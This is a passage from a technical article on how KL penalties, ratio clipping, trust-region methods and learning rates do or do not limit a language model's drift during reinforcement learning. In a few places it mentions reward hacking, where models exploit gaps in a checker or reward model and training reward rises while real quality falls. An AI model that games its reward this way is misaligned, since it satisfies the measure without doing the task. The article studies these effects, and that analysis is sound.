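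At equal β, $k_1$ in the reward did better on every benchmark. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 19% on the science subjects and 6% in math. It also did better with Llama, but there the gains were larger in math than in science. Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default.

However, for Qwen, $k_3$ in the loss at β = 0.05 scored within 2 points of $k_1$ in the reward at β = 0.1 on all five benchmarks. Halving β helped about as much as correcting the gradient, so the correct version may have scored higher mainly because it restrained the model less. The scores are less close for Llama, where $k_1$ at the higher β scored 4 points higher on MATH500 and 4 points lower in chemistry. A fairer comparison would match the runs by how far the models had moved. Tang and Munos did this and found little difference.

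In a further test with Qwen at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues compared three versions whose gradients are correct on average, two of which put the estimator in both the reward and the loss. After 150 steps, these three scored between 52% and 59% on biology, while $k_3$ in the loss alone scored 44%. The spread among the three gives a sense of the noise, and their lead over $k_3$ in the loss alone was not much larger than that spread.

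The penalty was more clearly useful when responses came from older versions of the model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the number puzzle Countdown, with highly asynchronous updates and β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward. Putting $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilized it. None of these four versions has an exactly correct gradient in this setting, so a penalty can evidently stabilize training without matching the theory.

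### Why equal β values can mean different restraint

The reward and the penalty compete, so the same β restrains a policy less when the software scales up the reward. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, set out the formulas for several algorithms. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation σ and leaves the penalty outside. Ignoring the choice of estimator,

$$
\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}
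=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[(r-\bar r)-\beta\sigma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big],
$$

so the effective β, measured against the original reward, is βσ. REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalizing, which scales both equally. *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not divide by σ at all. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a nominal β of 0.04:

| Setup | Effective β |
|---|---|
| GRPO, half of the responses right | 0.02 |
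| GRPO, 1 of 64 responses right | 0.005 |
| No division by σ | 0.04 |
| Penalty subtracted before normalizing | 0.04 |

GRPO's penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on prompts the model rarely succeeds on. Those are also the prompts where a single high score is most likely to come from a lucky guess or a gap in the checker.

The range of the reward can also change the effective β. A checker that awards 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 doubles the gap in reward between right and wrong answers, which halves the effective β if there is no division by σ. GRPO divides by σ, which also doubles, so its effective β stays the same.

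The penalty's strength also depends on how the program handles response length. For a 1,000-token response, the same β is 1,000 times stronger if the program subtracts the sum of the log-ratios from the reward than if it subtracts their average. GRPO's averaging does not weaken the penalty relative to the reward within a single response, because it divides the reward's gradient by the length too, but it does change the balance between prompts. Suppose a batch contains an easy prompt with 100-token answers, all correct, and a hard prompt with 1,000-token answers, some correct. Both prompts supply a penalty, but only the hard one supplies a reward gradient. Averaging within each response gives each token in the easy answers ten times the weight of a token in the hard ones. If the program instead weights all tokens equally, as verl does by default, the easy prompt's pull toward the reference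 model is ten times weaker relative to the hard prompt's reward.

A published β is hard to interpret without the estimator, its placement, the reward scale and the averaging rule. Results would be much easier to compare across codebases if papers reported the KL divergence each run reached.

### How much the implementation explains

A report that the KL penalty did nothing should count for very little against the theory if the team put $k_1$ in the loss, because on average there was no penalty. The same is true of a report that training collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward, because the penalty itself may have caused the collapse.

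GRPO's usual penalty is harder to judge. It restrains the policy, and in short runs with a small β it seems to behave much like the intended penalty. Its flaws are more likely to matter after thousands of updates, or when batches were sampled from an older policy. They might also explain why tiny penalties sometimes have large effects, as in the visual-spatial reasoning runs where a β of 0.0001 prevented collapse. If those runs used plain $k_3$ in the loss, and a token had become 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the penalty would push its probability back up with a weight of about 1, comparable to a typical advantage.

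Implementing the penalty correctly would still not answer the main complaint about it in math training. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy on the MATH test set rose as β fell, even with $k_1$ in the reward. The correct gradient seems to make the penalty less harmful without making a strong one worthwhile for math. The paper's charts of benchmark scores omit a model trained with no penalty (β = 0), so the gains in science show only that one penalty beat another.

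Faulty code can't explain the older evidence from RLHF either. Shah and colleagues note that RLHF with PPO includes the penalty in the reward, which avoids the problem with GRPO's loss. The copying that Ziegler and colleagues saw in their summarization models happened with the penalty in this correct form.

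## Does ratio clipping bound drift?

Ratio clipping helps keep individual updates small, though less reliably than its formula suggests, but it sets no limit on total drift from the starting model. Its effect on update size is part of the case for dropping the KL penalty.

Each update relies on responses from the sampling policy, which are informative only about policies close to it. Researchers call this range of nearby policies a trust region. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, directly limits the KL divergence between successive policies, but this requires computationally intensive second-order calculations. PPO's clipping is a substitute that requires less computation.

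### When the gradient vanishes

For a single token with probability ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, the gradient of the clipped objective is

$$
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \rho>1+\varepsilon,\\
0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \rho<1-\varepsilon,\\
\rho\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

With ε = 0.2, this gives:

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
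|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raises the probability | Raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Lowers the probability | Lowers the probability |

The min in the objective preserves the gradient when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, so that training can correct it. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the min and found that it performed extremely badly.

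The gradient also grows with the ratio. Suppose the policy sampled a token at a probability of 0.01, other updates have since raised it to 0.5, and its advantage is negative. The ratio is then 50, so the token's gradient gets 50 times its usual weight. The standard clip doesn't limit this weight, but some later methods add a cap for this case.

### Steps that the clip never checks

The clip does nothing when training takes a single gradient step on each batch of fresh responses, as may be the case in *GLM-5*'s reasoning stage. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that even with several steps per batch, the first is unclipped. Later steps can also overshoot, because the clip depends on the ratio before a step and doesn't limit the ratio after it. A token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.19 gets its full gradient, and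 a large enough step could take the ratio to 3. The paper argues that the real limit on each update therefore depends heavily on the optimizer, including its learning rate and momentum.

Language-model recipes may also use each response only once. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) split each batch of 64 prompts into eight minibatches and took one step on each. The clip then affects a response only if steps on earlier minibatches have already moved its tokens' probability ratios out of range.

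### How ratios leave the range

Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios while training a simulated humanoid to move. The largest ratio regularly exceeded 1 + ε, both in standard PPO and in a stripped-down version, which means clipping failed to bound individual ratios. However, the average KL divergence between successive policies remained limited in these well-tuned runs, so the experiment is not evidence that PPO's updates were too large on average.

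Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, although ε = 0.2 sets the upper limit at 1.2. They explained how a ratio can keep growing after its own gradient vanishes. All actions share the same network weights, so gradients from other samples can push a clipped action's ratio further past the limit. Momentum can do the same because it carries past gradients into the current step. Over 1 million samples, the conditions for this push held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

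These experiments used control tasks, so the figures may not apply to language models, but the mechanism should, because a language model also uses the same weights for every token.

The objective itself also permits large changes. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5 under the sampling policy. The first has an advantage of +1 and the second −1. With ε = 0.2, both terms stop changing once the policy reaches 60/40:

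| Policy | Clipped objective | KL divergence of the sampling policy from the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.2 | 0.02 nats |
| 99/1 | 0.2 | 1.61 nats |
| 99.9999/0.0001 | 0.2 | 6.21 nats |

The divergence grows without limit as the second answer's probability approaches zero, but the objective has the same value for the last three policies. Moving beyond 60/40 therefore doesn't improve the objective, and neither does moving back to it.

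Keeping the sampled token's ratio in range would not bound drift either. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy samples the first. An update could leave the first at 0.5, raise the second to 0.5 and lower the third to 0. The sampled token's ratio would be 1, but the divergence would be infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three options.

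These infinite values arise only when the sampling policy comes first in the divergence. In the order that the KL penalty uses, the divergence in the two-answer example can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. But whichever order is used to measure the change, the policy can still stop producing an answer that it used to give half the time.

### The moving anchor

Suppose clipping did hold every ratio within its range. It would still limit movement only since the latest batch, because the next batch comes from the updated policy and all ratios start again from 1. A token with initial probability $p_0$ could reach

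$$
p_n=p_0(1+\varepsilon)^n
$$

after $n$ batches, up to a maximum of 1. At ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 1% could reach $0.01\times1.2^{25}\approx0.95$ after 25 batches without ever leaving the range.

| Starting probability | Batches to reach 95%, upper limit 1.2 | Batches to reach 95%, upper limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 19 |
| 1 in a million | 76 | 56 |
| 1 in a trillion | 152 | 112 |

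The lower limit is about as permissive. At 0.8, a token can fall from 99% to below 1% in 21 batches.

These are the fastest changes an exact limit would allow. Real training rarely pushes one token in the same direction every time, and a token that the policy almost never samples gets few direct gradients. But many runs last hundreds or thousands of batches, so even much slower changes can add up. By contrast, a KL penalty toward a fixed starting model sets an optimum that doesn't depend on how long training lasts. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, a one-in-a-million behavior has a probability of about 7 in a million at that optimum.

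Clipping also allows more drift in longer responses. Li and colleagues show that if the ratios of all possible tokens stay within the range, the KL divergence at each position is at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$, or 0.02 nats at ε = 0.2. Over a 1,000-token response, that allows about 20 nats of drift from a single batch. For comparison, a fixed penalty with β = 0.04 and rewards between 0 and 1 keeps the optimum within 25 nats of the starting model for the whole run.

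### Ratios and probability mass

A ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy's behavior has changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prefer total variation, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across the vocabulary.

The table compares two changes under a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. It treats all the other tokens as a single alternative.

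| Change in the sampled token | Ratio | Further gradient in the same direction | Probability moved | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 2.00 | Off | 0.001 | 0.0003 nats |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | On | 0.19 | 0.18 nats |

The clip stops the small change, which would hardly ever affect the model's behavior. It allows a change that moves 190 times as much probability, after which the model departs from its usual choice one time in five instead of one in a hundred.

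The average of $|\rho-1|$ over the sampling policy's tokens is twice the total variation. Clipping checks $|\rho-1|$ on one sampled token at a time, so it is a very noisy test of total variation when most tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's math problems and removed the clip for tokens the policy had sampled with probability below 0.1. The reward rose much faster. When they removed only the lower limit, learning was fast at first, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both limits for these rare tokens worked best.

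They also listed the tokens that clipping blocked most often in another run, and found many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". The lists are weaker evidence because they also contain "the" and commas, which would probably appear in any count of frequent tokens.

### Masking by divergence

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which replaces the limit on the ratio with a limit on divergence. If $\mu$ is the sampling policy's probability for a token and $\pi$ its current probability, the simplest version multiplies each token's gradient by

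$$
M=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } |\pi-\mu|>\delta \text{ and } A(\rho-1)>0,\\
1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The second condition means the token's probability has already moved in the direction the advantage pushes it. Like PPO's clip, the mask never blocks an update that would move the probability back toward its value under the sampling policy.

At δ = 0.15, the rise from 0.001 to 0.002 passes and the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 triggers the mask. Most of the larger experiments with this version used δ = 0.2, which would allow both.

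The simple version checks only the sampled token, so it would also miss the change in the three-token example. A fuller version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens. The two versions performed about the same in Qi and colleagues' tests, so leaving out the other tokens may not matter much in practice.

The stability test trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. Training took four gradient steps per batch and used a low-precision number format, chosen partly to expose numerical problems. DPPO's accuracy came close to 100%, while the versions without a trust region collapsed.

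They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates on responses with negative advantages when the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. At most 0.5% of updates met this condition. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed. This is good evidence that a few large changes can ruin a run, and a rule that limits changes in probability targets them more directly than one that limits the ratio.

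In five larger setups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit and reached higher final scores on AIME problems. The results favor limiting updates by divergence rather than by ratio, although the same team designed the method and the comparison.

The theory behind DPPO is a less secure basis for it. Qi and colleagues prove that an update improves the reward if the estimated gain exceeds an error term. For responses of $T$ tokens and rewards of at most 1 in size, one form of that term is

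$$
2T(T-1)D_{\max}^2,
$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any position. At $T=1{,}000$ and $D_{\max}=0.15$, it is about 45,000, although the average reward can't change by more than 2. They also give a tighter form for long responses, which adds up the average total variation at each position and multiplies the sum by 4. Even an average of 0.001 per token then gives an error term of 4. The theory explains why smaller changes are safer, but the main support for the thresholds comes from experiments.

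### Pulling the policy back

A mask turns off the gradient beyond the boundary without correcting the move that crossed it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, raise this objection to DPPO. They first show that DPPO is equivalent to a clip whose width depends on the token:

$$
|\rho-1|\le\frac{\delta}{\mu}.
$$

At δ = 0.15, a token sampled with probability 0.001 can have a ratio of up to 151, while the ratio of a token sampled with probability 0.99 can't fall below about 0.85.

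Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), replaces the mask with a smooth weight:

$$
w=1-\operatorname{sign}\!\big(A(\rho-1)\big)\,\frac{|\pi-\mu|}{\delta}.
$$

Suppose the policy sampled a token with probability 0.50, the token's advantage is positive, and δ = 0.15. When the probability reaches 0.575, the gradient has half its normal weight, and at 0.65 it has none. At 0.70 the weight is −0.33, so the update lowers the probability. Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar correction for PPO, called a rollback.

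Across six training setups, DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the alternatives. GRPO often collapsed in the low-precision setups. DPPO was stable on a 30-billion-parameter model but often learned more slowly than DRPO. Training without any trust region did well in some setups but lost performance in three of the six, most clearly in one where accuracy fell from 25% to 17%. Whether training needs a trust region therefore seems to depend on the setup, and a poorly designed trust region can be worse than not using one.

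Yao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the correction outside the boundary, because using it only there worked about as well as the full method. This explanation is hard to assess because it depends on what their reported DRPO threshold of 12.5 refers to. If it is δ, the gradient never reverses, because no probability can change by more than 1 and the weight therefore stays between 0.92 and 1.08. If it is the penalty's coefficient, $1/(2\delta)$, then δ is 0.04 and the explanation makes sense. Qi and Zhou are lead authors on both papers, so DRPO is more a refinement of DPPO than an independent test of it.

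### Exact constraints and whole prefixes

Another approach is to enforce the KL limit directly. Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, compare the policy's full distribution at each position with that of the sampling policy. If the KL divergence exceeds a bound, they replace the new distribution $\tilde\pi$ with the closest one that satisfies it:

$$
\pi\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+\log\tilde\pi}{\eta+1}\right).
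$$

The method chooses η separately at each position. A larger η moves the result closer to the old policy. Storing every token's probability would take too much memory, but 5 to 10 tokens usually account for more than 99.99% of the total probability.

TROLL improved success rates over clipping by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in math and 7 to 18 in code generation. But its constraint is exact only for the corrected distribution used in the loss. The model's own output distribution can still lie outside the bound, so Becker and colleagues add a term that pulls it toward the corrected one.

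TROLL and DPPO limit each position separately, but small changes at many positions can make a long response far more or less likely. EPIC, a method from Li and colleagues, instead multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. It converts this prefix ratio $r$ to $r-1-\log r$, the same form as the $k_3$ estimator. The average of this quantity over the sampling policy's responses is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions of prefixes. EPIC allows more divergence as the prefix gets longer. It is still a clip, so it changes incentives but does not force the policy to stay within the limit.

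They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with eight updates per batch and averaged accuracy over four math benchmarks and three runs:

| Method | What the clip measures | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token's ratio | 28.7% |
| GSPO | Average ratio over the response | 32.8% |
| DAPO | Each token's ratio, with a higher upper limit | 35.5% |
| EPIC | Ratio of the whole prefix | 39.3% |

For each run, Li and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best score on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the figures. The gain from GRPO to DAPO is larger than that from DAPO to EPIC, so factors other than measuring whole prefixes also matter.

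According to Li and colleagues, *GLM-5* and DeepSeek-V4 clip individual tokens, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip whole responses.

### Stale responses and mismatched engines

Limits on each update matter more when training is asynchronous. Suppose a response comes from a policy that is four updates old, and each update raised the probability of one of its tokens by 6%. That token's ratio is already $1.06^4\approx1.26$ before the response contributes its first gradient, so a clip at 1.2 has an effect even if training takes only one step per batch.

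Agent tasks make this more common. An agent may take many turns and wait for tools between them, so updates can happen before it finishes. Its long responses also let more small differences accumulate. This explanation fits Lambert's report from TMax that instabilities became more common beyond 10 turns.

The mismatch between the inference and training engines adds to the problem. IcePop, the method in *GLM-5*'s reasoning stage, compares the probabilities that the two engines give each token under the weights that generated the response, and drops tokens where they differ by more than a factor of 2. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the training engine gives it 0.02, the ratio is 0.4, which is below the lower limit of 0.5, so the token is dropped. Unlike PPO's clip, this mask applies to ratios that are too high or too low whatever the sign of the advantage, and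 it still has an effect when training takes one step per batch.

IcePop also shares the weakness of other ratio limits. It would keep a token with a probability of 0.50 in one engine and 0.90 in the other, a difference of 0.40, because the ratio is only 1.8. Qi and colleagues found that the ratio between the engines' probabilities varied widely for rare tokens in a 30-billion-parameter model, while the absolute difference was more stable. Rare tokens come up often enough to matter, since Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of sampled tokens in the same model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

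DPPO accounts for both stale weights and engine mismatch by comparing the current training probability with the one the inference engine recorded. Many open-source systems instead compare it with an old probability recomputed in the training engine. When Qi and colleagues made only this change to a stable DPPO run, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. They also estimate that skipping the recomputation would cut training compute by about 25%. Their stability test did not combine recomputed probabilities with a separate mask like IcePop's, so it does not show that GLM-5's setup is unstable.

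### Total drift under a better trust region

All of these methods are meant to keep updates within the range where the sampled responses are a reliable guide. None of them directly limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, and Becker and colleagues say that TROLL does not constrain the policy to a fixed reference. A more accurate trust region can speed up drift, because it allows useful training steps that clipping would have blocked. Li and colleagues kept a separate KL loss with a weight of 0.001 in all their main runs.

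Qi and colleagues' RLHF experiment shows why the distinction matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. After 150 steps, the DPPO version had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. DPPO's training reward had risen from 51 to 70 by step 450, but checkpoints after step 150 scored lower on AlpacaEval. The researchers attributed the decline to reward hacking and reported the step-150 checkpoint.

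## Does a small learning rate bound drift?

A small learning rate limits how far each weight can move in a given number of steps, so it limits drift only if developers also limit the number of steps. Even then the limit is loose, because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in what the model writes.

### How far a weight can move

Most RL recipes for language models use the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient before applying it. Apart from a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, Adam changes a weight by

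$$
\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} ,
$$

where $m$ is a running average of that weight's gradients over roughly the last 10 steps, and $v$ is a running average of their squares over roughly the last 1,000. If the gradient is the same at every step, $m/\sqrt v$ is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by exactly η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ stays near zero and the weight moves less.

Some steps are larger than η. If a weight's gradient stays close to zero for a long time and then jumps, then with the usual settings $m$ gains a tenth of the jump and $v$ gains a thousandth of its square, so the step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx3.2$ times η. No sequence of gradients can produce a step larger than about 7.3 times η, and sustaining steps of that size would require the gradient to grow by 11% at every step. Over a long run, η per step is therefore a good working limit.

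At η = $10^{-6}$, 1,000 gradient steps in the same direction move a weight by about 0.001. A typical weight might be about 0.02 in size, so this is a 5% change. If the gradients are pure noise, the weight ends up only about 0.00003 from where it began, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A batch can include many gradient steps. At *DAPO*'s 16 per batch, 1,000 batches at the same learning rate would allow a movement of 0.016, about 80% of the weight's size.

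Adam also makes step size nearly independent of reward size. Hou (2026) points out in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* that multiplying every gradient by the same constant leaves Adam's update unchanged. This makes the learning rate a more predictable control than β, whose effect depends on the reward scale. But Adam also scales up weak gradients, so noise keeps moving the weights when the policy has little left to learn from the reward.

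### Rounding

Developers usually run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A weight must move half that distance before it rounds to a new value, which takes about 60 steps in the same direction at η = $10^{-6}$. If the direction of each step were random, it would typically take about 3,700 steps. A weight near 0.001 needs only about 4 steps in the same direction, because bfloat16 values are closer together near zero.

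If the software kept only the 16-bit weights, every step of $10^{-6}$ would round away and the weight near 0.02 would never change. Training software commonly avoids this by keeping a 32-bit master copy, in which neighboring values near 0.02 are about two billionths apart. The master copy accumulates the small steps, and the 16-bit weight changes once their sum is large enough, so rounding delays changes but doesn't limit their total.

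### From weights to outputs

Drift is a change in the policy's outputs, so a limit on each weight matters only if it also limits the KL divergence. For a small change δ to all the weights,

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta ,
\qquad F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,(\nabla\log\pi_\theta)^{\top}\big].
$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each combination of weight changes affects the policy's probabilities. There is no term proportional to δ because the divergence is zero at δ = 0 and can't be negative.

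In the yes/no example, the log-odds of "yes" can be treated as the only weight. At 50/50, $F$ is 0.25, so the formula gives a divergence of about $\tfrac12\times0.25\times0.01=0.00125$ nats for a small shift of 0.1, which is very close to the exact value. For larger shifts, the formula is only a rough guide. It gives 0.24 nats for the shift of 1.39 that takes "yes" to 80%, compared with the true 0.193.

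How KL grows over a run depends on whether the steps point the same way. If every step is the same, $T$ steps multiply δ by $T$ and the divergence by $T^2$. If the steps are independent and random, the divergence grows on average in proportion to $T$. Suppose a single step causes a divergence of one millionth of a nat:

| Gradient steps | KL if all steps align | KL if the steps are random |
|---|---|---|
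| 1 | 0.000001 nats | 0.000001 nats |
| 100 | 0.01 nats | 0.0001 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 nat | 0.001 nats |

Real training lies in between, since the reward pushes consistently in some directions and the rest is mostly noise. A smaller learning rate with proportionally more steps lets the model learn the same amount from the reward with less accidental drift. If developers cut η to a tenth and take ten times as many steps, the aligned part of the movement still adds up to 1 nat, but the random part falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 nats. However, if the reward consistently favors an exploit, movement toward the exploit is also aligned, and the smaller rate does not reduce it.

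The limit on individual weights does little to limit changes in the outputs, because a model has so many weights. Suppose one unit in a network adds up 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, using weights of size 0.02 with random signs. Its output is typically about 1.3. If each weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about 4.1, more than three times its usual size. If the changes were the same size but in random directions, the output would typically move by only 0.06. Gradient updates tend to produce changes that add up, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input.

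### Speed and destination

The learning rate sets how fast the policy moves, while a KL penalty changes where it ends up. The earlier example of a policy that starts out right 20% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, shows the difference. Plain gradient ascent on the expected reward raises the log-odds of the right answer by $\eta\,p(1-p)$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the current probability of the right answer. In this toy example $\eta$ acts directly on the log-odds, so its values are much larger than the learning rates used for language models.

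| Probability of the right answer | Steps at η = 0.1 | Steps at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 650 |
| 90% | 198 | 1,980 |
| 99% | 1,150 | 11,500 |
| 99.9% | 10,200 | 102,000 |

Both runs pass through the same policies and approach a probability of 1, where the divergence from the starting model is 1.61 nats. The run with the smaller learning rate only takes ten times as long. Progress also slows as $p$ approaches 1 because the gradient shrinks, but Adam would rescale the gradient and undo much of that slowdown.

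Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.5 makes both runs settle at 65%, the reward-tilted optimum from earlier, with a divergence of 0.47 nats.

A learning rate therefore bounds how far the weights move only if the number of steps is also fixed. For Adam, the bound is roughly the sum of the learning rates over all gradient steps, so 1,000 steps at $10^{-6}$ and 10,000 steps at $10^{-7}$ both let each weight move by at most about 0.001. Many recipes lower the rate toward zero on a fixed schedule, which also fixes the number of steps. A cosine schedule that decays to zero averages half its peak rate, so it allows half as much total movement as a constant rate at that peak over the same number of steps.

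A small learning rate no longer limits drift if developers train until the reward reaches a chosen level. Lowering the rate then makes the run longer, and the policy may drift just as far.

### How few weights change

RL leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged, and some researchers infer from this that it changes the model only slightly. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changes were spread over nearly all layers.

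The KL penalty did not explain this. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They attribute the unchanged weights mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write. DPO on unfamiliar text supports this explanation, since it left only about 7% of weights unchanged.

The learning rate and rounding probably also explain much of the apparent sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate so that rounding to bfloat16 erased fewer updates, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it mostly disappears when weights are stored in 32 bits. Supervised fine-tuning often uses a higher learning rate than RL, so comparisons between the two may partly reflect that difference.

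Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which hides some changes to very small weights. With a stricter test, equivalent to comparing the stored bits, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights had not changed in a newer set of models. Rounding is only part of the explanation, because the starting model evidently also influences where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights in one layer had changed in five RL runs from the same starting model, each using different data. The overlap between runs was about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

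These results show that RL at common learning rates makes small changes to individual weights, but they are poor evidence of low drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero became a reasoning model after more than 8,000 steps of RL applied directly to a pretrained model, yet 86% of its weights were unchanged. The share of unchanged weights also falls as training continues. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it fell to about 80% and then leveled off in a run with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a gradual decline during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, while accuracy fluctuated.

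### Limits on the direction of updates

According to the Fisher matrix, a parameter update of a given size raises KL much more in some directions than in others, so the same learning rate can be harmless or ruinous depending on the direction of the updates. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL on the policy's own samples tends toward the harmless directions, because a policy gradient reweights responses that the policy already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull it toward text from other sources. They call this effect an implicit "KL leash". They prove that after a sufficiently small step, the new policy diverges from the old one by at most about as much as the reward-tilted target of that step does.

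If the divergence of a step is at most $K$, they also derive a limit on the movement of the weights:

$$
\|\delta\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}} ,
$$

where μ is a lower bound on how sensitive the policy is to the weight changes involved. This follows from the quadratic approximation above. It runs from outputs to weights, so it doesn't turn a small learning rate into a guarantee about outputs. The leash also applies to one step at a time and depends on the step being small in the first place, which is the learning rate's job. With 1,000 aligned steps, the total divergence could be about a million times the divergence of one step.

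A comparison of two low-rank adapters gives some support to the claim about directions. LoRA is the usual form of low-rank adaptation, and PiSSA is a variant that starts the added matrices along the strongest directions of the original weights. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both methods for 200 steps, at learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$. At the higher rates, training with PiSSA often collapsed early, while LoRA was more stable.

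Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. When they trained only the half of the weights most important to those strong directions, KL rose more slowly than in normal training. If those weights were the most sensitive, steps of equal size should have made KL rise faster. Rounding may account for some of the slower rise, because the same weights also tend to be large.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, ask whether a low rank can itself replace the KL penalty. For an adapter of rank $r$ on a single $d\times k$ layer, trained for $t$ steps of plain gradient descent with gradient entries no larger than $G$, they derive a bound of roughly

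$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}\lesssim x\,e^{x},\qquad
x=\eta\sqrt{k}\,G\,t\,(1+\eta\sqrt{k}\,G)^{t}\,\big(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k\big)^2 .
$$

Rank matters less in this formula than the number of steps. For a layer with $d=k=2{,}048$, going from rank 4 to rank 128 raises $x$ by about 43%, while doubling the number of steps more than doubles $x$. Rottman and colleagues present the bound as a heuristic for why rank should matter, and it is far too loose to serve as a numerical limit. With the learning rate and step count from their experiments and $G=1$, the largest gradient their loss allows, the bound exceeds $e^{600}$ nats.

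Their experiments are more informative. They trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, for 300 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. Ranks of 64 and above produced about ten times as much KL divergence as ranks of 16 and below. They then compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B, using β = 0.05 for the runs with a penalty:

| Training method | Final reward with the penalty | Final reward without the penalty |
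|---|---|---|
| All weights | 3.0 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Just under 4.0 | Just under 4.0 |

Both LoRA runs stayed about ten times closer to the starting model than the corresponding full fine-tuning runs, and the penalty reduced KL only modestly with either method. Low rank can therefore limit drift in a short run more than a typical penalty does. But Rottman and colleagues used one random seed and the same learning rate for both methods. Low-rank adapters usually need a higher rate to match full fine-tuning, so some of LoRA's smaller drift may come from slower training.

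In the failed run, a weight could move by at most about 0.0015 over 300 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and that was enough for the model to lose all of its reward.

### Experiments that vary the learning rate

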